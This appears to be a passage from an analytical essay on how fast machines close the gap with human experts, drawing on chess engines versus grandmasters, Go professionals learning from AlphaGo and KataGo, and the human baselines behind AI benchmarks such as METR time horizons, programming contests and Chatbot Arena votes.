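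A straight line fitted to all three periods, with more weight given to the more precise estimates, rises by 32 points a year with a standard error of 15. This is close to the 30 that Sonas found against opponents of all strengths. The line passes within about one standard error of each estimate, so a steady gain fits the results reasonably well. A pause until 2003 followed by a rapid gain does too, and the nine games from before 2001 are too few to tell the two histories apart.

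The computers' lead in 2004–06 may also overstate their improvement, because their earlier opponents included Kasparov, Kramnik and Anand, who would be expected to do better than Ponomariov. Without Hydra's match against Adams, the lead falls from 172 points to 120. Even then, the computers did much better than in 2002–03, though the difference is below the usual threshold of two standard errors.

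### What was it reasonable to believe in 2003?

In 2003, nobody could have measured precisely how fast engines were gaining on elite grandmasters, but the long-term trend was also evidence. Across all 742 of Sonas's games, engines gained 30 points a year, with a standard error of only about 2.5 if the games were spread evenly over the fifteen years. The estimate for the elite was about ten times less precise, so it made little sense to ignore the long trend because of a flat stretch in so few elite games.

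One way to combine the two is to start with the long trend as an estimate for elite players, then adjust it using their games. Suppose someone had expected computers to gain 30 points a year on top players, give or take 15 because these players might differ from the rest. With 30 games per period and no change in results between periods, the elite games give an estimate of zero, give or take 24. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by their precision, gives 22 points a year, give or take 13. The flat results should have lowered the expected rate, but a continued gain would still have been much more likely than not.

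Someone who believed that grandmasters were quickly learning how to beat computers could reasonably have expected a lower rate. But Regan's grading of elite games, published later, put grandmasters' general improvement at around 5 points a year. To keep pace with engines gaining 30 points a year, they would have had to gain about another 25 every year by getting better at playing computers in particular.

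Sonas accurately described his results as "no measurable difference", but in the same ChessBase article he claimed that "somehow the top humans are improving just as fast, in other ways", which did not follow from those results. Coding Horror's blog post *Chess* went further, reporting that Sonas believed computers would never consistently beat the best players, when he had written only that it was not inevitable that they would.

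Several of his other conclusions hold up well. He was right that the best computers and the best grandmasters were about level in 2003, as far as anyone can tell from so few games. He was also right not to treat progress on the Swedish list as progress against people, and to ask how fast human players were improving before predicting when computers would pass them.

He conceded that the group of players who could compete with the engines might shrink from the top 200 to the top 100 or 50. After the second Bilbao match, Levy (2005) wrote in *8:4 final score for the machines* that he saw little point in anyone outside the top ten playing a leading program, and he wondered whether ten was already too many.

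## Do humans improve faster because they learn from machines?

Grandmasters would have needed to gain about 30 points a year, several times their usual rate, to keep up with the engines of 2003. They would most plausibly have done so by learning from the engines themselves. If experts learn from machines, how fast they improve depends on how good the machines are, so extending the two trends separately can give a wrong estimate of how fast the gap closes.

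Experts can learn from machines to play better in general, or only to play better against machines. Improvement that only helps against machines has a limit, because a player eventually has no bad habits left to correct.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go is a good place to look for general improvement because its machines overtook professionals suddenly. In 2015 the program Crazy Stone was rated just below 2000, on a scale where the best humans were rated about 3800. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. From February 2017 players could download Leela, a free program that was also stronger than any human.

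In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the probability of winning after its own best move and after the professional's move. The score for a move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a professional's move with a 49 per cent chance of winning would get 97 if KataGo's had 52.

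Shin and colleagues adjusted for differences between players and found that scores stayed nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. They had expected more progress before the machines arrived. Karlsson wrote in a popular essay that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. He corrected this after another writer, Gwern, pointed out that the bands on the graph show the uncertainty of the average, not the range of players.

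Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in their database. These novel moves came earlier in the game after 2016–17, and their quality rose more than that of ordinary moves. The scores below are relative to ordinary moves before the machines arrived.

| Type of move | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
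| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

They suggested that machines improved human play partly by encouraging players to try new moves. The table only weakly supports this. Novel moves were still slightly worse than other moves after 2016–17, and by this definition each game has only one. The extra gain on that move, averaged over the 60 moves the study graded per game, adds less than 0.01 to an average gain of about 0.60. Leaving familiar sequences early may have helped players later in the game, but the regression can't show this because it counts those later moves as ordinary ones.

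### Did Go players learn or memorise?

Professionals could have raised their scores simply by memorising KataGo's favourite moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left every earlier sequence in the database, but play had still improved.
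- They looked at replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice. These replies had also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, dated just before the machines arrived. Novelties copied from those games would then no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

The most detailed criticism, which seriously weakens all four tests, is in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* by tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player. Go players memorise patterns in one corner at a time, not positions of the whole board, so a game can be new as a whole while every part of it is familiar. In one of the blogger's practice games, the position was new by move 7, but through move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Early in a game there are also often more than ten moves of nearly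 equal value, so a player can memorise good moves that are not KataGo's first choice.

The blogger also objects that the study covers only the first 60 moves of a game that usually lasts about 240. In an earlier paper, Shin and others found no improvement beyond that point. If so, players may have copied better openings without understanding them well enough to play better afterwards.

Memorised openings still help against a machine, but they can close only part of the gap if most of the decisive mistakes come later.

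*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about later moves. The researchers used the program Leela Zero to grade 749,190 moves from professional games played between 2015 and 2019. Before Leela's release, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning probability on each of their first 15 moves. Afterwards, they lost 0.756 points less per move, a reduction of 30.5 per cent.

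Choi and colleagues also compared players under 27 with older ones, expecting the younger group to use the programs more. Younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players over the first 30 moves of a game, but by only 0.050 more over the first 180. Each player makes half of these moves, so the younger group's extra gain totals 3.0 points over the first 30 moves and 4.5 over all 180. Each player's other 75 moves therefore contributed about 1.5 points, or 0.02 per move, a tenth of the extra gain per move in the first 30.

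That is a small gain, though winning probability is a poor measure of skill late in a game. A player whose chance of winning is only 10 per cent can't lose 15 percentage points with one bad move. The measure therefore exaggerates opening mistakes compared with later ones, as tuesdaybornwhale points out, and it may miss some improvement in the second half of the game.

### The judge and the missing control group

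Like chess players, Go players who train with engines may learn to match the grading program's choices, which would raise their scores without improving their play. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now practise every day with programs such as KataGo, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. Players do seem to copy these programs. In Choi and colleagues' data, the rate at which younger players matched Leela Zero's first choice rose 3.1 percentage points more than the rate for older players, but only 1.8 points more when any of the program's top five moves counted as a match.

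Game results avoid this problem because they don't depend on an engine's evaluations. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older players before 2017 and 58.5 per cent from 2017 onwards. By Elo's formula, their lead grew from 22 to 60 rating points. But the two groups contain the same people throughout, and teenagers would normally gain on middle-aged opponents over a few years. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated the younger players' gain at 2.4 percentage points, or about 17 rating points. Better opening moves accounted for only 19 per cent of that gain.

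Everyone could use the programs, so neither study has a group of players without access to them. Comparisons by age and by country partly make up for this. In Japan, interest in AlphaGo was much lower than in China and South Korea, and move quality improved less. If the groups differ only in how much they use the programs, these comparisons underestimate the programs' effect. They would overestimate it if younger players, or players in China and South Korea, were improving faster for other reasons. Before Leela, however, move quality followed similar trends among younger and older players.

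Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional play after the release of Crazy Stone, which was far weaker than the professionals. This supports the view that the machine has to be stronger than the learner, because a general trend towards more computer practice should have had some effect then.

Together, the two Go studies provide good evidence that professionals learned better openings from machines, but much weaker evidence that they became better at the rest of the game. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total for about 15 years, but their share soon rose to as much as 37 per cent after Leela's release. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages, which could have improved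 their play there even if the machines had taught them nothing about it.

The best players changed most. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. This difference matters if "human experts" means the best players, since a machine has to beat them.

### Training with chess computers

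Chess provides something closer to a real control group, because Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) followed about 20,000 players from 1970 to 2000. Western players gained on Soviet players after 1977, and the difference disappeared after 1989, when both groups had access. On average, access raised a player's rating by about 11 points.

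The gain was concentrated among players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. It was also larger in places with few local tournaments, so the computers seem to have helped by replacing scarce human opponents. Early machines gave better practice when the human played White. Western players' moves improved more with White than with Black, but that difference could be due to chance.

The eleven-point estimate probably understates the benefit. Gaessler and Piezunka knew which players could buy a computer but not which ones used one. They also measured improvement mainly by Elo ratings. If all Western players improved together, their ratings would reveal the gain only through games that linked them to Soviet players, either directly or through other opponents. The estimate based on average error avoids this problem and points in the same direction, but it is too imprecise to settle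 the matter.

Training with computers also had a drawback. Players with access to them were less successful at exploiting their opponents' blunders, perhaps because computers rarely blunder. Practice against a machine is therefore not always as useful for games against people.

If players can learn general skill only from engines stronger than they are, the very best had little to learn until around 2003, when engines caught up with them. Engines have since become much stronger than the best players. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a direct test of whether top players can learn from a machine, with four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. The researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and chose puzzles that illustrated them. The grandmasters solved a first set, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles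 based on the same ideas.

All four grandmasters did better on the second set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. With 12 to 16 puzzles in each set, their combined score rose from about 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. Luck alone would not usually produce a gain that large if the two sets were equally hard, but the second may have been easier. No comparison group took both tests without seeing the solutions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. One grandmaster found the right move for one idea at first but missed it in a later puzzle. Elite players can probably pick up some of a machine's ideas in a short time, but the experiment did not measure how many rating points those ideas are worth.

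### Learning to beat machines

In 2003 Sonas argued that grandmasters could do better against engines by changing their style. He and Stefan Fischl had noticed that players who often beat people by sacrificing material did worse against computers than their ratings predicted. Sonas measured style by how often players sacrificed material and won against opponents within 100 points of their own rating. The grandmaster average was 10 or 11 per cent. Yasser Seirawan, John van der Wiel and Joel Benjamin were at 7 to 9 per cent and did considerably better than expected against computers. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov had at least about twice those percentages and performed at least 200 points worse than expected.

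A sacrifice that wins against a person often works because the defender makes a mistake under pressure. A computer is more likely to find the defence and keep the extra material. This makes the pattern plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

Sonas charted 30 players but gave neither a correlation nor the number of games each had played. Even if those 30 had played all 742 games in his collection, they would average only about 25 each. With ten games, the standard error of one player's result is about 90 points, so luck alone would leave the unluckiest of 30 players about 180 points below expectation. Luck would be much less likely to leave three of them 200 points below, or to affect attacking players in particular. For 30 players, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.36 to pass the usual 5 per cent test, and readers can't check whether this one did.

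The players also faced different machines under different conditions. Kasparov met Deep Blue in six-game matches, where Sonas thought fatigue hurt the human. A link between style and results doesn't prove that a player can do better by changing style. An attacking player who stops attacking may lose some of the strength that made them a leading grandmaster. Kasparov's win over X3D Fritz in a closed position fits Sonas's advice, but it is only one game.

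If the 200 points were real and a player could recover them all in five years, the player would gain 40 points a year, faster than engines that gained 30. After five years, the extra gain would stop while the engines kept improving. Few grandmasters had that much to recover. This kind of learning could have delayed the machines' lead in 2003 but not prevented it.

Programmers can adapt too. Sonas mentioned Gambit Tiger, a version of the engine Chess Tiger that its makers had tuned to do better against people, even where its moves were not objectively stronger. He thought grandmasters might still adapt better because they could experiment against a strong computer at home. That advantage mattered mainly while the two sides were close, since a change of style can't make up a gap of many hundreds of rating points.

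### How far can learning narrow the gap?

A simple model, for illustration only, shows what general learning could do. Suppose machines gain m points a year, and humans gain a points a year by themselves plus k points for every point by which the machines lead. If G is the gap, humans gain a + kG a year, so the closing rate is

dG/dt = m − a − kG.

As the gap grows, humans learn faster, until they gain as many points a year as the machines. The gap then stays at

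G* = (m − a) / k.

With m = 40 and a = 2, G* is 380 points if k = 0.1 and 3,800 if k = 0.01. Starting from a gap of zero, the gap after t years is G*(1 − e^(−kt)), which gives these values:

| Years after drawing level | No learning (k = 0) | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 380 | 362 | 240 |
| 23 | 874 | 781 | 342 |
| 50 | 1,900 | 1,495 | 377 |
| Eventual gap | No limit | 3,800 | 380 |

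In this model, learning never lets humans catch up as long as m is greater than a. If k is 0.1, humans improve almost as fast as machines within a few decades, but they are about 380 points behind and would score only about 10 per cent against them. If k is 0.01, humans fall behind almost as fast as they would without learning, and after 23 years the gap is 93 points smaller than it would otherwise have been.

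### Chess and Go since the machines took over

Chess engines and the best grandmasters were about level in 2003, and the top rating on the Swedish list then rose by about 41 points a year, so m = 40 is reasonable. *Chess_db* (2026) estimates Stockfish's rating at 3645 in games with classical time limits, 763 points above Carlsen's peak. The model with k = 0.01 predicts a gap of 781 points after 23 years, but this agreement means little because so few games connect engine ratings to human ones. If the true gap were 100 points larger or smaller, k could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.025.

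Human progress is a better test. With k = 0.1, the best players would have gained an average of 25 points a year since 2003 and would now be gaining 36. Regan's grading of elite tournaments suggests they gained about 5 a year between 1979 and roughly 2010. Bilalić and colleagues found that the accuracy of the top 20 levelled off in the early 2010s, even as the engines' lead kept growing. As far as the grading can be trusted, these results rule out a k as high as 0.1 for elite chess. They also count against any constant k large enough to matter, because with such a k humans should have improved faster as the gap widened.

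The rise in draws after 2020, which followed the release of Stockfish 12, may be a sign of faster progress. Ben-Moshe and Genesove report that this version was about 130 points stronger than the one before. In the model, widening the gap by 130 points adds only 13 points a year to human progress if k = 0.1, and 1.3 if k = 0.01. At either rate, gains as large as the draws seem to imply would take more than three years. Ben-Moshe and Genesove also note that players had sometimes doubted engine evaluations, especially in closed positions. A more trustworthy engine could therefore have raised k, but the draws may also have other causes.

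Go players responded much faster. Choi and colleagues (2023) fitted a trend in which the improvement per opening move grew from about 0.15 percentage points just after Leela's release to 1.3 by the end of 2019, more than half of the original loss of 2.47. Over 15 moves, an improvement of 1.3 points per move adds up to about 20 percentage points of winning probability, equivalent to about 140 rating points against an unchanged opponent.

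This is a very generous estimate, because a small early advantage raises a machine's estimated chance of winning far more than it raises a human's actual chance against another human. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, reducing the bonus for playing second by one point lowered White's estimated chance of winning on an empty board from 60 to 44 per cent. Most of the gain also can't be repeated, since a player who has eliminated half of the loss in the opening has only the other half left to eliminate. Professionals had decades of opening errors to correct when the machines arrived, which would explain a burst of progress better than a constant k does. Neither study measured how much the programs improved over the same years, so it is unknown whether the gap in Go narrowed even during the burst.

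The model's weakest assumption is that humans always learn more from machines when the gap is bigger. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engine evaluations often depend on long sequences of precise moves that most players, especially non-experts, can't carry out. If an engine improves by finding more such sequences, humans may have little more to learn from it. Suppose humans can gain at most 8 points a year by learning from machines, however strong the machines are. With the same m and a as before, the gap then grows without limit, by at least 30 points a year. The plateau in chess accuracy fits such a ceiling better than a constant k.

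Machines that explain their moves could increase how much people can learn from them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a model that gives reasons for its moves in ordinary language. Researchers could test whether explanations speed up learning by repeating the grandmaster experiment with two randomly chosen groups, one that sees only the engine's moves and one that also reads the reasons.

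## Which human experts should today's AI systems be compared with?

A match between an engine and a grandmaster compares them directly. Today's AI systems also write software, run experiments and draft legal documents, and most of that work has no equivalent of a match. To compare a system with people, researchers have to recruit participants, give them the same tasks and record how they do. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with such a human baseline and 305 without one.

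Researchers who do test people have to decide whether to compare later systems with the original human results, a new group of experts, or experts who use AI themselves. The original results are enough to track how much machines have improved. To find out whether a machine is now better than the best people, researchers need to test current experts. An employer who wants to know whether an expert still adds anything needs results from experts who use AI.

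### Guidance on testing people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and external tools. It proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a reasonable standard for "human-level" performance, but it doesn't measure whether AI systems are catching up with experts. A system may overtake the typical adult years before it overtakes a specialist, just as chess engines beat club players years before they beat grandmasters.

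The rule about equal conditions is also hard to apply to experts. If the system under test has no AI assistant, the experts shouldn't have one either, even if they use one every day at work. The test is then fair, but it measures the experts under conditions they no longer work in.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should report how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications they had and how much time they got. Developers should also report important differences between the human and AI tests. If they tested nobody, they should explain why. For a comparison that runs over several years, readers also need to know when the human test took place and which AI tools the people could use.

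### The human times behind METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, relies on a frozen baseline for its best-known measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by the time people need, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, however long the model takes.

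To get the human times, METR has people attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of two and eight hours count as four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the testers have less context for a task than professionals who do similar work every day. This makes the horizons too long when read as expert time. Leaving out failed attempts could make them too short, if the people who failed would have been the slowest to finish.

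Long tasks are the weakest part of the baseline. In a January update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest, whereas in the old set it had measured six of the 14. Paying someone to spend several days on a task they may fail is expensive, but these tasks matter most for the newest models.

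*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from consulting, investment banking and corporate law, provides a check on such estimates. Experts who had not worked on the tasks carried out 96 of them from scratch. The estimated time for these tasks averaged 1.70 hours, and the measured time was 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24 per cent too long. (The paper gives 33 per cent, apparently because it used the 1.82-hour average for the whole benchmark instead of the average for the 96 tasks.)

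An error of that size would hardly affect METR's trend. METR put the horizon of an early version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes, an increase of about six and a half doublings. If the human times were right for short tasks and 24 per cent too long for long ones, the error would add about 0.3 of a doubling, or 5 per cent of the growth. Estimates could be much worse for software tasks that take days than for office tasks that take an hour or two, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to account for most of the trend.

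Any one model's horizon is far less certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or about three to twelve hours.

METR has also revised the baseline. In January it changed the human times for 26 tasks and added, removed or redefined others. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

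If programmers have become faster since METR timed its testers, today's experts would finish the same tasks in less time. The listed horizons are then too long, and their growth overstates how fast machines are closing the gap with experts. The size of this bias in the machines' favour depends on how much experts have improved, which METR's method leaves out by design.

### Live programming contests

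Programming contests give researchers an inexpensive, current baseline because strong contestants already enter them and try their hardest. At the 2025 world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic division, where contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. The model led for most of the ten-hour contest but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough in 2025 for the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions to mathematical problems.

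A year later OpenAI won both divisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. The system also won the heuristic contest, even though the organisers had chosen a problem they expected to suit humans.

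At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, another OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it in first place. A perfect score, like Deep Thought's 4–0 win over Levy, gives only a lower bound on the machine's lead.

Contests also set new problems every year, so scores from different years can't be compared directly. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said that two of the 2026 AtCoder problems were much harder than any the team had seen from AtCoder before. The system had typically solved everything in earlier contests in under an hour, but in 2026 it needed about three hours for one problem and longer for another. Without the tests on old problems, these longer times would make it look as if the system had slowed down.

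The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, illustrates how much the choice of reference matters. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports these results for systems built on the language model Nemotron-3-Ultra:

| | IOI 2025 problems | IOI 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system's score | 502 | 535.4 | +33 |
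| Gold-medal threshold | 438.3 | 361.1 | −77 |
| System's lead over the threshold | 64 | 174 | +111 |

The system's score rose by 33 points, but its lead over the gold threshold rose by more than three times as much because the threshold fell. The threshold may have fallen because the problems were harder or because the contestants were weaker, and the scores don't show which. Part of the system's gain also came from its developers building the 2026 version specifically for the contest.

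Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms that the best human score in 2026 was 498.27. The developers themselves report that their AI system scored higher, with the same time, internet access and number of submissions as the contestants. The contestants were nearly 400 school students, so outscoring the best of them does not show that the system can beat the best programmers.

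Ranks within a contest are easier to compare over time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's IOI system was at the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. If contestants' ability follows a bell curve, the system gained about two standard deviations on them in one year. This gain is a closing rate because each percentile compares the system with that year's contestants.

Time limits probably exaggerate the machine's lead. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score on the 2026 heuristic problem, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. An employer who can wait a week might see a smaller difference. Equal time also doesn't mean equal cost, since a developer can use much more computing power in the same number of hours. Contestants normally work without AI, so we can't tell from a contest whether a machine would beat the same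 people if they had the tools they use at work.

### Can researchers still find experts who work without AI?

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment to measure how much AI tools help experienced programmers. Fortune reports that it recruited 16 open-source developers, who expected the tools to speed them up. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, 246 in all according to a participant's post on domenic.me, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Experts with AI were therefore a weaker baseline than experts without it, at least for speed.

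METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now shortened tasks by 18 per cent for the returning developers (with an interval from 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer). Neither result was clearly different from zero.

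METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another said working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

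An experiment understates how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 25 per cent of the developer's time. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the experiment measures a saving of only 17 per cent.

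This kind of selection makes an assisted baseline too low, so a machine working alone looks better relative to assisted experts than it is. Selection may also make unaided baselines too high, because the experts who still agree to work without AI may be those who lose least by doing so. Testing them would overestimate how well the average expert works unaided.

METR could avoid selection bias in the tasks by giving every developer the same ones, or by randomly assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. But randomising by developer would make people who depend on AI even less willing to take part. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to work without AI for a few days.

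Self-reports don't require anyone to give up AI. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because someone may use AI to quickly build things they would not otherwise have built. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These answers are weak evidence on their own, since the developers in 2025 expected to be faster but were slower.

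Faster work on individual tasks may also not lead to more finished work. O'Reilly cites CircleCI, an automated software testing provider, which analysed 28 million runs of its customers' tests and builds. The number of runs had risen by 59 per cent, but the median team's runs on the main version of its software had fallen by 7 per cent. An assisted baseline that measures how quickly experts write code could therefore rise while they deliver no more than before.

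A programming contest could provide a cleaner baseline for experts who use AI. EdexLive's *Indian Women Coders shine at TCS CodeVita 2026* (2026) reports that the 30 finalists of one large contest took part in an extra round with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the organisers also ran each of those systems alone on the same problems, they could see whether the best programmers still added anything. Contestants would have to work without AI only in the normal rounds, which they enter willingly.

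### Experts with help for half of the job

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built *TasteVal* to measure skill at designing machine-learning experiments and interpreting the results. In each of eight research tasks, a human expert or an AI model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out, so the experts had AI help with coding but not with thinking. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

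Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with experts by how much computing each needs to reach the same score. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was ahead of the experts, though possibly only slightly.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started. At least two experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, while the model's result is an average over six runs per task. If three experts attempted each task and their multipliers typically varied by a factor of two, the best expert would be about 1.8 times as good as the average one. Against average experts, Opus 5.5 would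 have a multiplier of about 4 instead of 2.3.

The ban on experts using AI to design experiments and interpret results, by contrast, favours the model. If consulting a model cut the computing experts needed by a factor of 2.3, the model's lead would disappear. The tasks may favour machines as well, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose ones with quick feedback and easily verified scores. But the experts' runs cost about 30 times as much as the model's, so equal spending would probably have widened the model's lead.

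The rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The final score relative to the experts, regardless of compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Someone could use the same experts and runs to argue either that machines have suddenly begun to improve much faster relative to experts or that nothing unusual has happened.

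### When the judges change

The quality of an essay or a research idea depends on judges' opinions, unlike completion times and contest scores. If the judges become stricter or more lenient, a system's ratings can change even if the system doesn't.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and see answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can then vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The paper analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

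The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent over the period and, for a given pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Visitors who picked one of the answers did not become worse at telling them apart, as the stronger model's share of those votes was flat in 2024.

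People may have started asking harder questions because they knew AI could answer more of them. Chen and colleagues had only labels for the questions' language, topic and difficulty, not the text. But the rise was still 1.30 points a month among easy questions in English. It also appeared when the same visitor judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, though a "visitor" here is a network address and could be several people. Newcomers who arrived later were also stricter from their first vote. Changes in the questions may still explain some of the rise, but most of it probably comes from the judges.

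The models improved greatly between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the end of that period would score about 78 per cent against one from the start. Yet the share of all votes in which visitors rejected both answers rose from 19.4 to 20.6 per cent. Anyone who tracked only these rejections would have concluded that the models had made no progress.

This reverses the problem with chess ratings. Comparing chess players with each other hides any improvement they share, while grading their play reveals it. On Chatbot Arena, the grading standard drifts, but comparing new models with old ones reveals improvement because the old models don't change.

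Researchers can also use old models to correct the grading. For each model, Chen and colleagues used the pairs that did not include it to estimate how much stricter visitors became each month, then subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. For 18 models with many votes, this reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction works whether the judges have become stricter or the questions harder, as long as the change affects all models about equally.

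Comparing a machine with a frozen human baseline underrates the machine if judges have become stricter since the experts were scored. Suppose judges accepted 80 per cent of experts' answers in 2023 and accept 80 per cent of a machine's answers today. If their standards have risen in between, the machine is better than those experts were, although the scores are the same. Researchers can avoid this bias by mixing the old human answers with the machine's and having today's judges rate both.

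Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used a human-written reference in this way in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper on a scale from 0 to 10. They then adjusted their system to match the researchers' preferences and had it choose six ideas from the same pool again. A few weeks later, the researchers rated the new selection and the same human idea.

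The ratings of the AI ideas had risen by an average of 0.29 points, but the rating of the unchanged human idea had risen more, by 0.44. Subtracting each researcher's change on the human idea from their change on the AI ideas left a difference of −0.16, with a confidence interval of −0.77 to 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judges' standards had drifted and that the improvement was not real, but their data are too weak to support either conclusion. The rise of 0.44 has a confidence interval of −0.12 to 1.01, so it could be due to chance. The corrected difference is too imprecise to rule out a real gain of 0.29. To detect a gain of that size four times out of five, they would have needed about 550 researchers instead of 63. Using several reference ideas per person would also have helped, because one rating of one idea is very noisy.

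The correction also assumes that seeing an idea twice doesn't change how people rate it. If familiarity makes an idea seem better, the human idea would benefit every time, but an AI idea would benefit only if it appeared in both rounds, as fewer than three of the six did on average. The correction would then remove too much. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at AI ideas that had not appeared in both rounds, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which is again consistent with no gain or with a substantial one.

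The judges on Chatbot Arena became stricter, while the Duke researchers, if they changed at all, became more lenient. Anyone correcting for this drift therefore can't assume its direction and needs to include reference items in every round of judging.

Judges could also measure human progress where there is no engine to grade it. They would rate old and new work by both experts and machines at the same time, without knowing which is which. The difference between the ratings of the experts' new and old work would be their improvement, and the same subtraction would give the machines' improvement. The closing rate would be the machines' improvement minus the experts'.

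### How much does a frozen baseline distort?

If machines improve by m a year and experts by h, comparing machines with a fixed human baseline overstates how fast the gap is closing by a factor of m / (m − h). This factor is close to 1 when machines improve much faster than people.

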